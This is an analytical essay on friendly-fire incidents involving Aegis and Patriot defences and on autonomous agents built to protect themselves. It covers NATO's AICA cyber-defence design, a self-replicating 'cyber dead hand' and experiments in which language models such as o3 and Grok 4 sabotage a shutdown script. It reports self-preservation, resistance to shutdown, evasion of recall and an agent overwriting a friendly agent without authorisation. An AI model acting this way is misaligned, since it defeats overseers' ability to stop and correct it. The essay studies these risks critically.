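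The second jet was about five nautical miles behind the first. Its crew saw the first missile explode and another one launch, and considered ejecting. The pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun the missile and told the weapons officer to "give it one more second". They saw the missile's motor burn out. About five seconds later it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, shaking the jet, and fell into the sea. They then landed on the carrier.

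AP reports instead that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact, and The Washington Times says the missile "deactivated". If the cruiser did stop it, one human check worked that night, though very late. The aircrew's account is more detailed and is consistent with the missing cease-fire order, so the pilot's manoeuvre and the spent motor more likely explain why the missile did not hit. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

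Investigators called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". He left the command in January 2025, although accounts differ on whether he was dismissed or had finished a normal tour. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame for failing to see how much risk had built up through poor equipment and limited training. That is fair, because after so many aids had failed, Hodges had few ways to work out what was happening in two minutes.

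### Fear, rules and the value of waiting

Fear probably affected the Gettysburg's crew. They had been under attack for hours, and investigators said "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced their ability to understand what was happening. But according to Eyer, a ship defending the group during an attack also has orders to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". Even a calm captain who followed those orders and believed that the IFF worked would have fired.

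The missile battery example, in which hitting an enemy is worth +100 and hitting a friend −500, shows why a fearless machine might do the same. Suppose an unknown track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet before the IFF query, and it does not answer. If the IFF misses only one friendly jet in 100, the chance that the track is a friend falls to about 1 per cent, and firing is worth about +94. If the IFF misses half of them, the chance is 33 per cent and firing is worth −100. A machine that did not know about the fault would still calculate +94 and fire.

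AP says the report largely faulted the crew for poor training and for relying too much on technology. This reliance is a form of automation bias, since they took the missing friendly signal as evidence about the jet when it reflected a problem with their equipment. An automated system could avoid this error by counting its own failures, which should have been easy at eleven a day. It could then lower its confidence in a missing reply without relying on one shift to tell the next.

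The Vincennes case better supports Arkin's claim that armed robots could wait longer before firing because they need not fear for themselves. The ship's computers had the right altitude, but crew members under stress reported that the climbing aircraft was descending. A machine that read the altitude directly would not have made that mistake.

Prengaman and colleagues give a sample rule that allows automatic launch only against tracks faster than 500 knots. It would have spared both the airliner, which was flying at about 380 knots, and the Super Hornet, which was flying at 300. It would have allowed a shot at the Exocets that hit the Stark, if the ship's radar had tracked them. But it would not have covered the slow drones and some of the slower cruise missiles that the Houthis were firing. Officers in the Red Sea would therefore have had to lower the threshold, and the returning jet might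 then have been fast enough to meet it.

The Jarrett's gun is the counterexample, because it fired at once under a fixed rule, without any fear for itself. On the Gettysburg, the officers' self-preservation is hard to separate from their job. They were protecting their own lives, several hundred shipmates and a carrier with thousands aboard, and all three were reasons to take the same shot.

There is no sign that Aegis or Phalanx resisted a stand-down order in any of these incidents. On the Gettysburg, the calls to cease fire failed because of a breakdown between people.

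A machine's clearest advantage may be that it can calculate how long it can safely wait. An aircraft at 300 knots takes 12 seconds to cover a nautical mile, so the Super Hornet would have come less than a mile closer during ten more seconds of checking. A supersonic missile travelling half a nautical mile per second would cover five miles in the same time. An officer in a crowded control room may treat both as an emergency, but a computer could set a deadline for each track and hold fire until then. The extra time would help only if it brought new information, such as a voice call from the carrier or a radar report from another ship, and not just ten more seconds of silence from a broken IFF receiver.

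## Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Crews on land can have as little time as the Gettysburg's officers did. Patriot is an American radar and guided-missile system that protects troops and bases from aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In the same period, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending their own battery.

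### How a battery finds, classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of missile launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar scans the sky and tracks the objects it detects. Software compares each object's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria and labels it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew combines the label with outside information, such as reports from the battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries, and applies the rules of engagement.

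*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, a human in the loop must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system can fire without authorisation and the human is on the loop, supervising it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and traces many of its problems to the origin of its automatic mode. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders fighting a nuclear war would have tolerated a lot of risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and tracks are easier to misidentify.

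When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for a person to take part in every step. Hawley thinks the Army's pride in the results led it to trust the mode too much. Aegis gives naval officers four levels of automation, but Patriot's automatic mode was mostly either on or off, with few points at which a crew could influence an engagement.

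### A rule for protecting the radar

An anti-radiation missile homes in on the signal from a radar. Aircraft use these missiles to destroy air defences, and a battery that loses its radar cannot protect anyone. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot had no assigned air defence role in Iraq. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. This meant that a crew with no mission to shoot at aircraft could still destroy one if the software had mislabelled it as an anti-radiation missile.

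The rule leaves little time because the missile is flying straight at the radar that detects it. At twice the speed of sound, it would cover about 40 kilometres in a minute. Crews can sometimes save a radar by switching it off, which removes the signal the missile follows, but then they can no longer see ballistic missiles. An Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query can't confirm the danger because, like a missile, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't answer.

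### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) describes what the Patriot crew saw, as reconstructed by the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired.

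The symbol was wrong because the criteria for assigning it were very broad. They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent matched them. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria help protect a battery against many kinds of missile, but they endanger any aircraft that flies like one. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

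The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have shown the failure. Ground crew had tested it successfully before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but it had no codes loaded for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may not have mattered, because a loss of power to the whole IFF system would have disabled Mode 1 too.

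The lack of a reply also seemed to the crew to be stronger evidence than it was. The software used it as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile, so the crew could not use it as an independent check on the label.

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could get the better information held elsewhere only by radioing battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

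US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded the crew had followed the existing rules. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, argues that accidents in complex systems can come from unsafe interactions between parts, even when no part has failed. Much of this accident fits that description. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, but the radar and software worked as designed, and the crew acted as they had been trained to.

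### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar, 24 March

The next day an American anti-radiation missile did hit a Patriot battery. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an F-16. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but caused no casualties.

According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy one. That is an easy mistake, since an enemy battery would also lock on before firing and a pilot may have only seconds to respond. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to notice what the radar was tracking. This detail is less certain than the rest because the Defense Science Board's summary does not mention it.

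Other pilots had similar scares. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth's account of aircrews who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft for help breaking a Patriot's lock. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

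### The missile that wasn't there, 2 April

On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed White's F/A-18 near Karbala as it headed back to its aircraft carrier, killing him. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had already told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This was meant to give people a second look at the target.

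According to Hawley, this safeguard failed after electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* describes such "ghost tracks", which could appear when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired a PAC-3 interceptor. The PAC-3 uses its own seeker to find the target as it gets close, and with no missile there, it homed in on White's aircraft.

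Central Command described the order differently. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing the command's summary, reports that one battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and notified the headquarters, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

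Unlike the official summary, Hawley's version explains how a jet could be mistaken for a much faster missile. He also worked on the Army laboratory's review of the accidents. But he was writing more than a decade later about what another officer had intended.

The two versions suggest different remedies. If Hawley is right, one command both prepared a launcher and permitted it to fire, and designers could have separated the two. If the summary is right, people did take their second look and approved the shot anyway.

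The second battery's report deserved less weight than it received. Suppose one such track in 100 is a real missile, and a battery is 20 times more likely to report a missile when there is one than when there isn't. One report raises the chance of a real missile to about 17 per cent, and a second, independent report raises it to 80 per cent. But if the same interference caused both reports, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 17 per cent. The Patriot crews were comparing one Patriot radar with another, whereas the officers who dismissed the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 could compare satellites with radars.

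### Self-protection without a goal

Like the warships' systems, the Patriot software made no plans to keep itself running. The crew shot down the Tornado because commanders had decided in advance that a match for an anti-radiation missile justified firing in self-protection. Without that rule, the crew would have had no authority to fire at a track with that label.

The rule mattered less on 2 April because the software had labelled the track a ballistic missile, and Patriot's main job was to stop those. The forward battery may have felt more urgency because it believed it was a target, but its authority to defend others was sufficient reason to fire.

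The Air Force controlled the Patriot units, and after the second shootdown it needed only an order to withdraw their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. There is no sign that any battery resisted, and the software had no planner that could have searched for a way around the order.

### How often the batteries were wrong

Patriot crews engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the intercepts successful and the ninth probably so. Adding the two friendly aircraft they shot down brings the total to 11 engagements, so Hawley puts the fratricide rate at two in 11, or 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* gives three in 12, or 25 per cent, because it includes the F-16. However, the F-16 fired the shot in that incident and no Patriot missile hit it, so 18 per cent is the better measure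 of how often a Patriot engagement was a mistake.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriots shot down an aircraft on roughly one in 20,000. Because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every ballistic missile engaged, even a very rare error could account for a large share of the shots. If the batteries had shot down an aircraft on one sortie in every 4,600, they would have destroyed as many friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

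A trial with a few dozen aircraft would probably miss an error that happens once in thousands of flights. In 2005 DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, said that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

### Which fixes lasted

A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire, so Hawley believes the Air Force's restriction after 2 April took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction did no harm in 2003 only because there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. The table lists the main changes up to 2017, when Hawley published his account.

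| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Launchers on standby, after the Tornado | Did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18 |
| No firing without Air Force permission, after the F/A-18 | Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017 |
| More oversight of decisions to engage | The Army adopted it |
| Training on errors like those of 2003, and on how to question the software's labels | The Army added it to older courses |
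| Much longer training, and more time in the same job | The Army had not adopted either by 2017 |

Hawley reports that the same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script.

Mode 4 identification had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had shown the resolve to fix it. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. These changes would have addressed the Tornado's fault, because its IFF test had taken place before the engines started.

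### Whether a supervisor can overrule the machine

After the war Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect them to stay alert. People are bad at watching a system that almost always works, and they are slow to take over when it fails.

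To overrule the machine in that one minute, an operator has to understand how the software labeled the target and know enough about the airspace to see why that label might be wrong. After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience and drilled them in set procedures. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

The rarity of the errors adds to the difficulty. About 60 batteries operated for 30 days and shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 900 battery-days. A crew could serve through more than two years of such fighting without a fatal mistake, and nearly all of that experience would encourage it to trust the software. Even conscientious people can develop automation bias this way. Close calls were more common, so crews that heard about them could learn caution sooner.

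One reply is that better training and identification would be enough. The Tornado shootdown best supports this view, because the board of inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented it. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification and shared data, but also more control for crews. *Machine Failing* argues that experience probably wouldn't have helped much, because even veterans would have had very little time and information to override the software. It blames a development process that gathered operators' views only when the design was nearly complete and too expensive to change.

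Both sides are partly right about the Tornado. An expert crew would still have had no data link and no reply from the aircraft, but might have known that the label could change and waited for more of the minute. The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to explain. If Hawley's account is correct, the track did not come from the aircraft, so even a perfect transponder might not have exposed it as false. A different kind of sensor might have exposed it by showing that nobody had launched a missile. Having more people involved did not help, because operators at two batteries and a headquarters all accepted the same false target.

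In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". It remained unpublished until 2005, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how specific the original warning was.

Hawley would keep automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving each shot. Operators therefore have to learn when to trust the system and when to doubt it. Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for that job.

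### Friendly losses in the Iran war, 2026

No official finding has established that automated ground defences played a part in the loss of any friendly aircraft during the 2026 war with Iran. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. Later press reports, summarised in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, said a Kuwaiti fighter had probably fired the missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which covers losses up to September, gives the cause only as friendly fire.

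*US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports a preliminary finding that another American aircraft shot down the F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December.

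## NATO's design for a cyber-defence agent that protects itself

The Patriot crews followed a self-protection rule, but their software could not plan. A NATO research group has designed a software agent, the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), that can plan and has a duty to protect itself. Scientists from 11 countries worked on it from 2016 to 2019, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019). *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes the agent's *reference architecture*, an outline that member countries could follow so that their versions would work together.

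### A defender inside a cut-off vehicle

The agent runs on a computer aboard a single military vehicle, ship or drone. Its designers assume that malware has already infected the computer, so the agent's job is to find the malware and destroy or weaken it. They also assume that the vehicle is often out of contact, because the enemy is jamming its radio or it is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. The crew, if there is one, probably has neither the skill nor the time to fight malware.

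The agent works in a cycle. It collects data from the vehicle's computers and from itself, and compares the data with known patterns to work out what is happening. If something looks wrong, a planner lists the possible actions, predicts the result of each, and then considers what it could do next, which produces a tree of possible futures. Another component chooses the plan whose predicted result best fits the mission's goals. The agent then carries out the plan and checks the effects.

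The agent might find an altered system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission while the vehicle is in combat. It could do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. The planner might predict that losing the radio would make one of the vehicle's weapons malfunction. The agent then has to weigh the safety of its data against the safety of the crew and the success of the mission. In combat, it takes one of the first plans available instead of waiting for a better one.

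Omohundro's argument about the chess robot applies to this kind of planner. If nothing else aboard can fight malware, the planner will usually give low scores to futures in which the malware has deleted the agent.

### Twenty-eight seconds

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, by De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, includes an appendix called "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA", which follows an agent through an imaginary attack with illustrative times. The agent, Blue-17, guards a device such as a phone on a military network. Two friendly agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23, guard other devices, and a command node supervises all three.

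| Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Enemy malware enters Blue-17's device |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node for instructions |
| 3 | With no answer, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting for them |
| 12 | Blue-17 isolates the malware |
| 23 | A reply arrives from Blue-23, with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
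| 28.3 | Blue-17 puts a copy of itself on Blue-23's device |

The command node has less than three seconds to answer the first request, too little time for a person who needs 15 seconds to decide. But Blue-17 has isolated the malware by the twelfth second, so the later decision about Blue-23 is less urgent. Blue-17 could have ignored Blue-23's messages and kept trying to reach the command node. Instead, it overwrites Blue-23, a friendly agent, five seconds after receiving one bad reply.

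The evidence for overwriting Blue-23 is thin. De Lucia and colleagues first write that Blue-23 "may be compromised", then treat this as established in the next step. Suppose that one friendly agent in 100 is compromised and always sends an invalid signature, while jamming corrupts one genuine reply in 20. An invalid signature would then come from a compromised agent only about 17 per cent of the time. Before the overwriting, software on Blue-23's device checks cryptographically that the request came from an authorised agent, but it does not check whether that agent has judged the situation correctly.

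The article does suggest some restraints. A less autonomous version would consult a human analyst whenever its confidence was low or moderate. Several devices might have to agree before an agent could copy itself, and an agent that found itself outside its own network would have to delete itself. The Morris worm of 1988 and the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, both spread further than intended.

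### Orders to survive and orders to obey

Kott and colleagues write that the agent must be "mindful of the need to exercise self-preservation and self-defense". This rule has a legitimate purpose, because it is meant to protect the agent from malware that hunts for it, not from commanders who want to switch it off. But several of the detailed requirements conflict with the limits on the agent.

| Requirement | Limit | Conflict |
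|---|---|---|
| Stay hidden from malware | Report to the controller on request, with data that help to show whether the agent is trustworthy | A report may reveal the agent |
| Resist compromise | Let a controller direct the agent and change its software | An enemy with stolen credentials could send the same commands |
| Work without communications | Accept human control when circumstances permit | The agent may have to judge whether they do |
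| Copy itself to friendly machines in exceptional conditions | Take destructive action only on its own computer, under rules of engagement | Replacing another agent destroys software elsewhere |

The third conflict matters most for human control. Jamming physically blocks communication, but the agent has to judge whether malware is listening. If it suspects so, it has good reason to stay silent. Its commander then cannot tell whether the agent is hiding, the enemy is jamming the radio, or the malware has defeated the agent.

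Kott and colleagues describe what should happen when the communications link works. The agent might ask whether to delete a suspicious program. If an authenticated answer arrives, the agent checks that it can carry out the instruction, then replies that it will or explains why it cannot. If no answer comes, it decides for itself. This procedure is sensible when the agent has chosen to ask a question, but less useful to a commander who wants to stop the agent without being asked. It is also vulnerable to forged stand-down orders.

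The limit on destructive action is also unclear. The introduction confines such action to the agent's own computer, but Blue-17 destroys software on another device, and a later chapter would let the agent "under some circumstances, even attack". The inconsistency may be because different people wrote these parts. Anyone building the agent would have to decide which limit to follow.

A commander cannot rely on an agent's report alone to know that it is working properly, because malware that had taken over the agent could send the same report. An appendix on security proposes *remote attestation*, in which another machine checks evidence about the agent's software from a protected chip. The chips it describes measure the software only at start-up, so they would not detect an attack on a running agent.

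In the later book on the design, Kott puts some limits on the agent's self-preservation. In exceptional cases, safety may require the agent to contact a human controller, enter a fail-safe mode or destroy itself. It must also not deceive its human operators, although it may deceive malware. These limits are useful, but a builder would still have to give them priority over the agent's other goals.

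Even if the designers removed every mention of self-preservation, the agent might still protect itself, because its planner would still predict that the vehicle is worse off without its defender. Since the written rule and this instrumental reason both favour self-protection, an investigator who saw the agent avoid a shutdown would have trouble telling which was responsible. One test would be to delete the rule and provide a second agent that could take over at once.

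Kott is also sceptical about letting people intervene while the agent is fighting. He compares the agent to a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road. The passenger, who is out of practice and may not be paying attention, would probably do worse than the car, and people are even less suited to the speed and volume of events inside a computer. He would prefer supervisors to shape the agent beforehand through its goals, training and tests, and to adjust its goals later without taking it offline.

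The comparison is persuasive for choices that take a fraction of a second, but it doesn't cover the whole 28-second scenario, in which Blue-17 spends almost ten seconds waiting for replies. A supervisor could let the agent isolate malware by itself but insist on approving any attempt to overwrite a friendly agent. The drawback would be that a compromised agent might stay in place for as long as the link was down.

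### What the agent might learn

Enemy malware changes quickly, so Kott and colleagues want the agent to learn from experience. In one of their sketches, it stores past sequences of actions with a score for each result. Suppose it has just taken two actions and its target is a score of at least 0.75. It finds a stored sequence that began with the same two actions and scored 0.83, then takes the remaining actions in that sequence.

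An agent that trained mostly on jammed networks would store many sequences in which it asked the command node for help, waited, and lost ground to the malware. Sequences in which it acted immediately would tend to score better, so it would copy those. De Lucia and colleagues write that it would be undesirable for Blue-17 to learn that asking its commanders is generally fruitless. A trained habit of bypassing people could persist after the radio link improved.

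Rewards can have a similar effect. Another appendix describes AGENTX, a deliberately simple agent that manages decoy servers and calls other agents or people for help. One part of its reward is the number of justified calls divided by the number of false alarms. After ten justified calls and one false alarm, this part equals 10. Another justified call would raise it to 11, but another false alarm would cut it to 5. A call would therefore raise the expected value of this part only if the agent were more than 83 per cent sure that the attack was real. As a result, people would hear least about the uncertain cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

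AGENTX's other two rewards are for drawing attacks towards the decoys and saving computing resources, so it is not rewarded for obedience. Its designers meant it only as an illustration and left out self-protection to keep it simple.

Kott and colleagues also leave open how much an agent should learn during a mission. The most cautious option is to switch learning off. The most permissive would let the agent's goals change as it fights, so tests before deployment would predict less reliably how it would respond to a later order to stand down.

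### What has been built since

The prototypes have been much simpler than the design. An international working group spent 2021 building one called AICAproto21. Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues (2023) report in *Case Study A* that it could respond to an indicated attack with a defensive action. They left automated reasoning for later work, so the prototype offers no evidence about whether a planning agent would try to preserve itself. They also found that the software might be too demanding for small computers such as those on drones.

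Another prototype, built by the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, was tested at NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia in November 2022. Six teams had to keep the power on at an imaginary military base while they attacked one another's networks. Three teams, chosen at random, had the agent, which mapped the network and advised them on what to do next. Argonne says that all six teams kept their power grids running, with or without the agent.

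*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) also measured how long the teams' systems stayed up and collected the teams' own assessments. It found that the agent's automated responses and its interactions with operators could be improved. With three teams on each side, the exercise could have detected only a large benefit. The exercise tested advice to people at their desks, whereas the original design was for a vehicle that nobody could reach.

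Less ambitious forms of autonomous defence are already in use. *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper by Wilson and Donnelly, lists systems that detect intrusions, quarantine machines or install patches without waiting for a person. Self-healing networks can cut off an affected section and undo unauthorised changes. In competitions run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems have found and repaired software flaws by themselves, whereas AICA's job is to fight malware that has already got in.

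Wilson and Donnelly rely heavily on material from technology companies, so their performance figures deserve caution. However, they acknowledge that AI systems cannot currently wage fully autonomous cyber warfare against each other. They also warn that a defensive AI might overreact to harmless events, or that an attacker might corrupt its data and turn it against the network. An office network usually has administrators available, so the tools defending it have less need to hide or act alone than an agent aboard a jammed drone.

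Théron and Kott estimated in 2019 that AICA would not be ready for daily military use for 10 to 15 years, or until between 2029 and 2034. The proposed development plan leaves stealth, trustworthiness and human interaction to its last phase. By then, engineers would already have built the planner and given it the ability to learn, and might find either hard to change.

### MonsterMind and the problem of firing back

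AICA is mainly a defender. MonsterMind, the US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for blocking cyberattacks automatically, may have had authority to retaliate as well as defend. Former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, in a Wired interview published in August 2014, said the software would search internet traffic for the beginnings of a foreign attack.

*New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) quotes the magazine's claim that the NSA's MonsterMind software "would automatically fire back, with no human involvement". Wired's companion article, *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014), says more cautiously that the system could be used for retaliation, and that few details were available. It describes MonsterMind as still in development, while The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* calls it a plan. All these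 accounts rely on Snowden, and they do not establish whether the NSA finished the system or let it strike back.

Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries. SecurityWeek quotes his example, in which someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and the United States would then fire at Russia. If the software is right about whether traffic is hostile 99 per cent of the time and about who sent it 80 per cent of the time, about one counterattack in five will hit an innocent party.

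Nothing in these reports suggests that MonsterMind would have protected itself. As Snowden described it, the software would react to patterns in network traffic, which it could do without planning or having a reason to keep itself running. The danger was that it would direct the retaliation its owners had authorised at the wrong country.

### A dead hand that copies itself

A retaliating system has more need to survive if it must act after its government has fallen. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that states may want a "cyber dead hand", an AI agent that retaliates against an enemy's infrastructure if their own leaders are dead or their country has lost its internet connection. This would appeal most to smaller states that want a deterrent but cannot afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind could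 lead them to deploy it before testing it properly.

Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that there is no public evidence that any state has deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. In 2025 they thought the main technical obstacle was still planning a whole operation reliably, and that AI's growing ability to complete long tasks would probably overcome it.

Their main concern is that the agent could copy itself. A rogue armed vehicle eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither. An agent with copies in many countries could survive the loss of any one computer, and the remaining copies could replace those that defenders removed. Designers might build in copying as a self-protection rule. The agent's planner might also find that making copies helps complete the mission, which would be instrumental self-preservation.

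AICA may copy itself only to friendly machines that accept the copy. A cyber dead hand would have copies on machines whose owners had not agreed to host them and might not know about them, so its own government could struggle to recall it. If each of 100 copies independently has a 99 per cent chance of receiving and obeying a stand-down order, the chance that all of them stop is only about 37 per cent, and one remaining copy might be enough to restore the rest.

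The agent would also need a reliable sign that its government had fallen. The Soviet Perimeter system required evidence of nuclear explosions as well as a loss of contact with the leadership. Losing an internet connection is much weaker evidence, since a damaged undersea cable could cut off a small country in peacetime.

Such an agent might not work, because AI systems still fail in unfamiliar conditions and an enemy would try to confuse them. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can interpret computer networks more easily than a physical battlefield, since data travels in standard formats with clear labels. They add that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without adapting.

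The worms are good evidence that crude software can do enormous harm, but poor evidence that a state could build a dependable deterrent, which has to strike the right enemy and otherwise do nothing. Clear labels don't solve that problem, because an attacker can forge them. But an unreliable dead hand might be more dangerous than a reliable one, so its unreliability should reassure a government's enemies only if the government knows about it and leaves the weapon switched off.

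Another difficulty is that capable AI models are large, so defenders might notice them moving between networks. Dubber and Lazar point to several breaches in which thieves took hundreds of gigabytes without prompt detection, which shows that defenders could miss the transfers. They also argue that an agent need not put a full copy on every machine. Running the model afterwards is harder to hide, because it uses a lot of computing power that somebody is paying for. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model spread across distant computers would be slow, though they regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

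Dubber and Lazar doubt that an international ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and inspectors could not examine one without learning the secrets that make it effective. Code also spreads more easily than nuclear material. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, criminals soon used them. Dubber and Lazar also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent while the most reckless states and criminals ignored it.

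They are probably right that a ban would be hard to verify, but keeping the weapon secret would make it a weaker deterrent, as happened with Perimeter. That gives states some reason to hold back even without a treaty. Governments can also avoid complacency by strengthening their defences while they negotiate limits.

Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping such agents away from proxy groups, developing ways to detect and disable them, and dividing critical networks so that an intruder cannot move freely through them. They also recommend keeping manual controls and offline records for services such as water and electricity. If a waterworks can run by hand, its operators can disconnect infected computers without cutting off the town's supply.

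## Experiments in which language models resist shutdown

Perimeter and the Patriot software could not plan, and the first prototype of NATO's cyber-defence agent left out automated reasoning. Their records therefore can't show whether a machine that plans would resist a stand-down order. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can plan, and developers now let them operate computers by themselves. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to shut down or replace these models during simulated work.

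### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked models to fetch and solve maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut down the model's computer. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes the first trials, in which OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

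The full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs without an instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the message added that an unfinished task was no excuse, and fell to 2 per cent only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

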